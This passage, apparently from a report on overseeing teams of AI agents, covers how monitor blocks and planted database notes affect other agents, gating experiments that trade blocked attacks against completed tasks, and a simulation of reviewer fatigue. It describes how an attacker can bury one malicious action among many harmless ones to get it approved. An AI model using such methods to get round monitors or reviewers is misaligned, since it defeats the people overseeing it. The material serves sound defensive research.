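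A block can also mislead other agents. If the coordinator receives an empty reply instead of the report, it may wrongly conclude, as in a database outage, that the order doesn't exist. Or suppose an agent has issued a refund and the monitor then blocks the confirmation email. When the customer asks again, the coordinator finds no confirmation, and the shop pays the refund twice.

The monitor should therefore tell every agent waiting for the result that it blocked the action, and which earlier steps have already taken effect. The coordinator can then send the customer a neutral message and take no action on the refund. If the database agent has read a planted note, the shop can remove the note from the database and restart the agent with an empty context window, so that the agent isn't isolated for longer than necessary. Detecting a problem leaves this later work undone, so *AIR* (2026) proposes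 a complete incident response process for agents, along with rules for three types of agent.

Anthropic's classifier can block a task when the orchestrator delegates it, but if it finds a problem when the sub-agent returns, it only adds a security warning to the results. The orchestrator can keep working, although it still reads text that may contain an attack.

Ray measured how blocking changes an agent's later behaviour by running a single agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate:

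| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks but also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7-billion-parameter gate, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking led some runs to take a new path that ended in a successful attack. If the agent acts partly at random, chance may explain some of these cases. Blocking opens more new paths in a team of agents, because each block can change what several agents do next.

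### How people cope with many alerts

Sending every doubtful case to a person is only safe if that person has time to read it. At five minutes each, the shop's 2,383 alerts would take about 199 hours a month to review, more than a full-time job. The 148 alerts from the higher threshold would take about 12 hours, but they include only 48 of the 100 unsafe runs, compared with 85 in the longer list. The shop would still find more unsafe runs with the shorter list if the longer one made reviewers so tired that they recognised fewer than 56% of its genuine alerts.

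Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this effect in a simulation. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan labelled as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and those above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

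R(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onward. Turan varied the share of actions sent for review and counted the dangerous ones that got through:

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed if the reviewer sees everything |
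|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was always worse than letting some actions pass unchecked. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a monitor that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the monitor sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

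Turan presents these as modelling results and acknowledges that they follow from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, and two thirds of the actions are dangerous, so the best shares in the table would not apply to a real queue. A reviewer also has no single correct answer to give. Three language-model reviewers with different instructions agreed only moderately on the same 125 actions (Fleiss' κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious one labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

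Data on human reviewers suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. The paid testers in Anthropic's study did worse as sessions went on, but even early on they rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of plans. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

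A reviewer needs context as well as time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approving an action properly requires keeping track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions, and that current interfaces don't support this. For the email at e₈, the shop could put the customer's original question, the planted note, the list of addresses and the recipient on one screen. Evidence on which displays work best is limited. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on human oversight is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks.

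The shop can test its reviewers by adding a few invented leaks to their queue each week. If the reviewers start to miss them, the shop can raise the threshold for less serious alerts or hire another reviewer.
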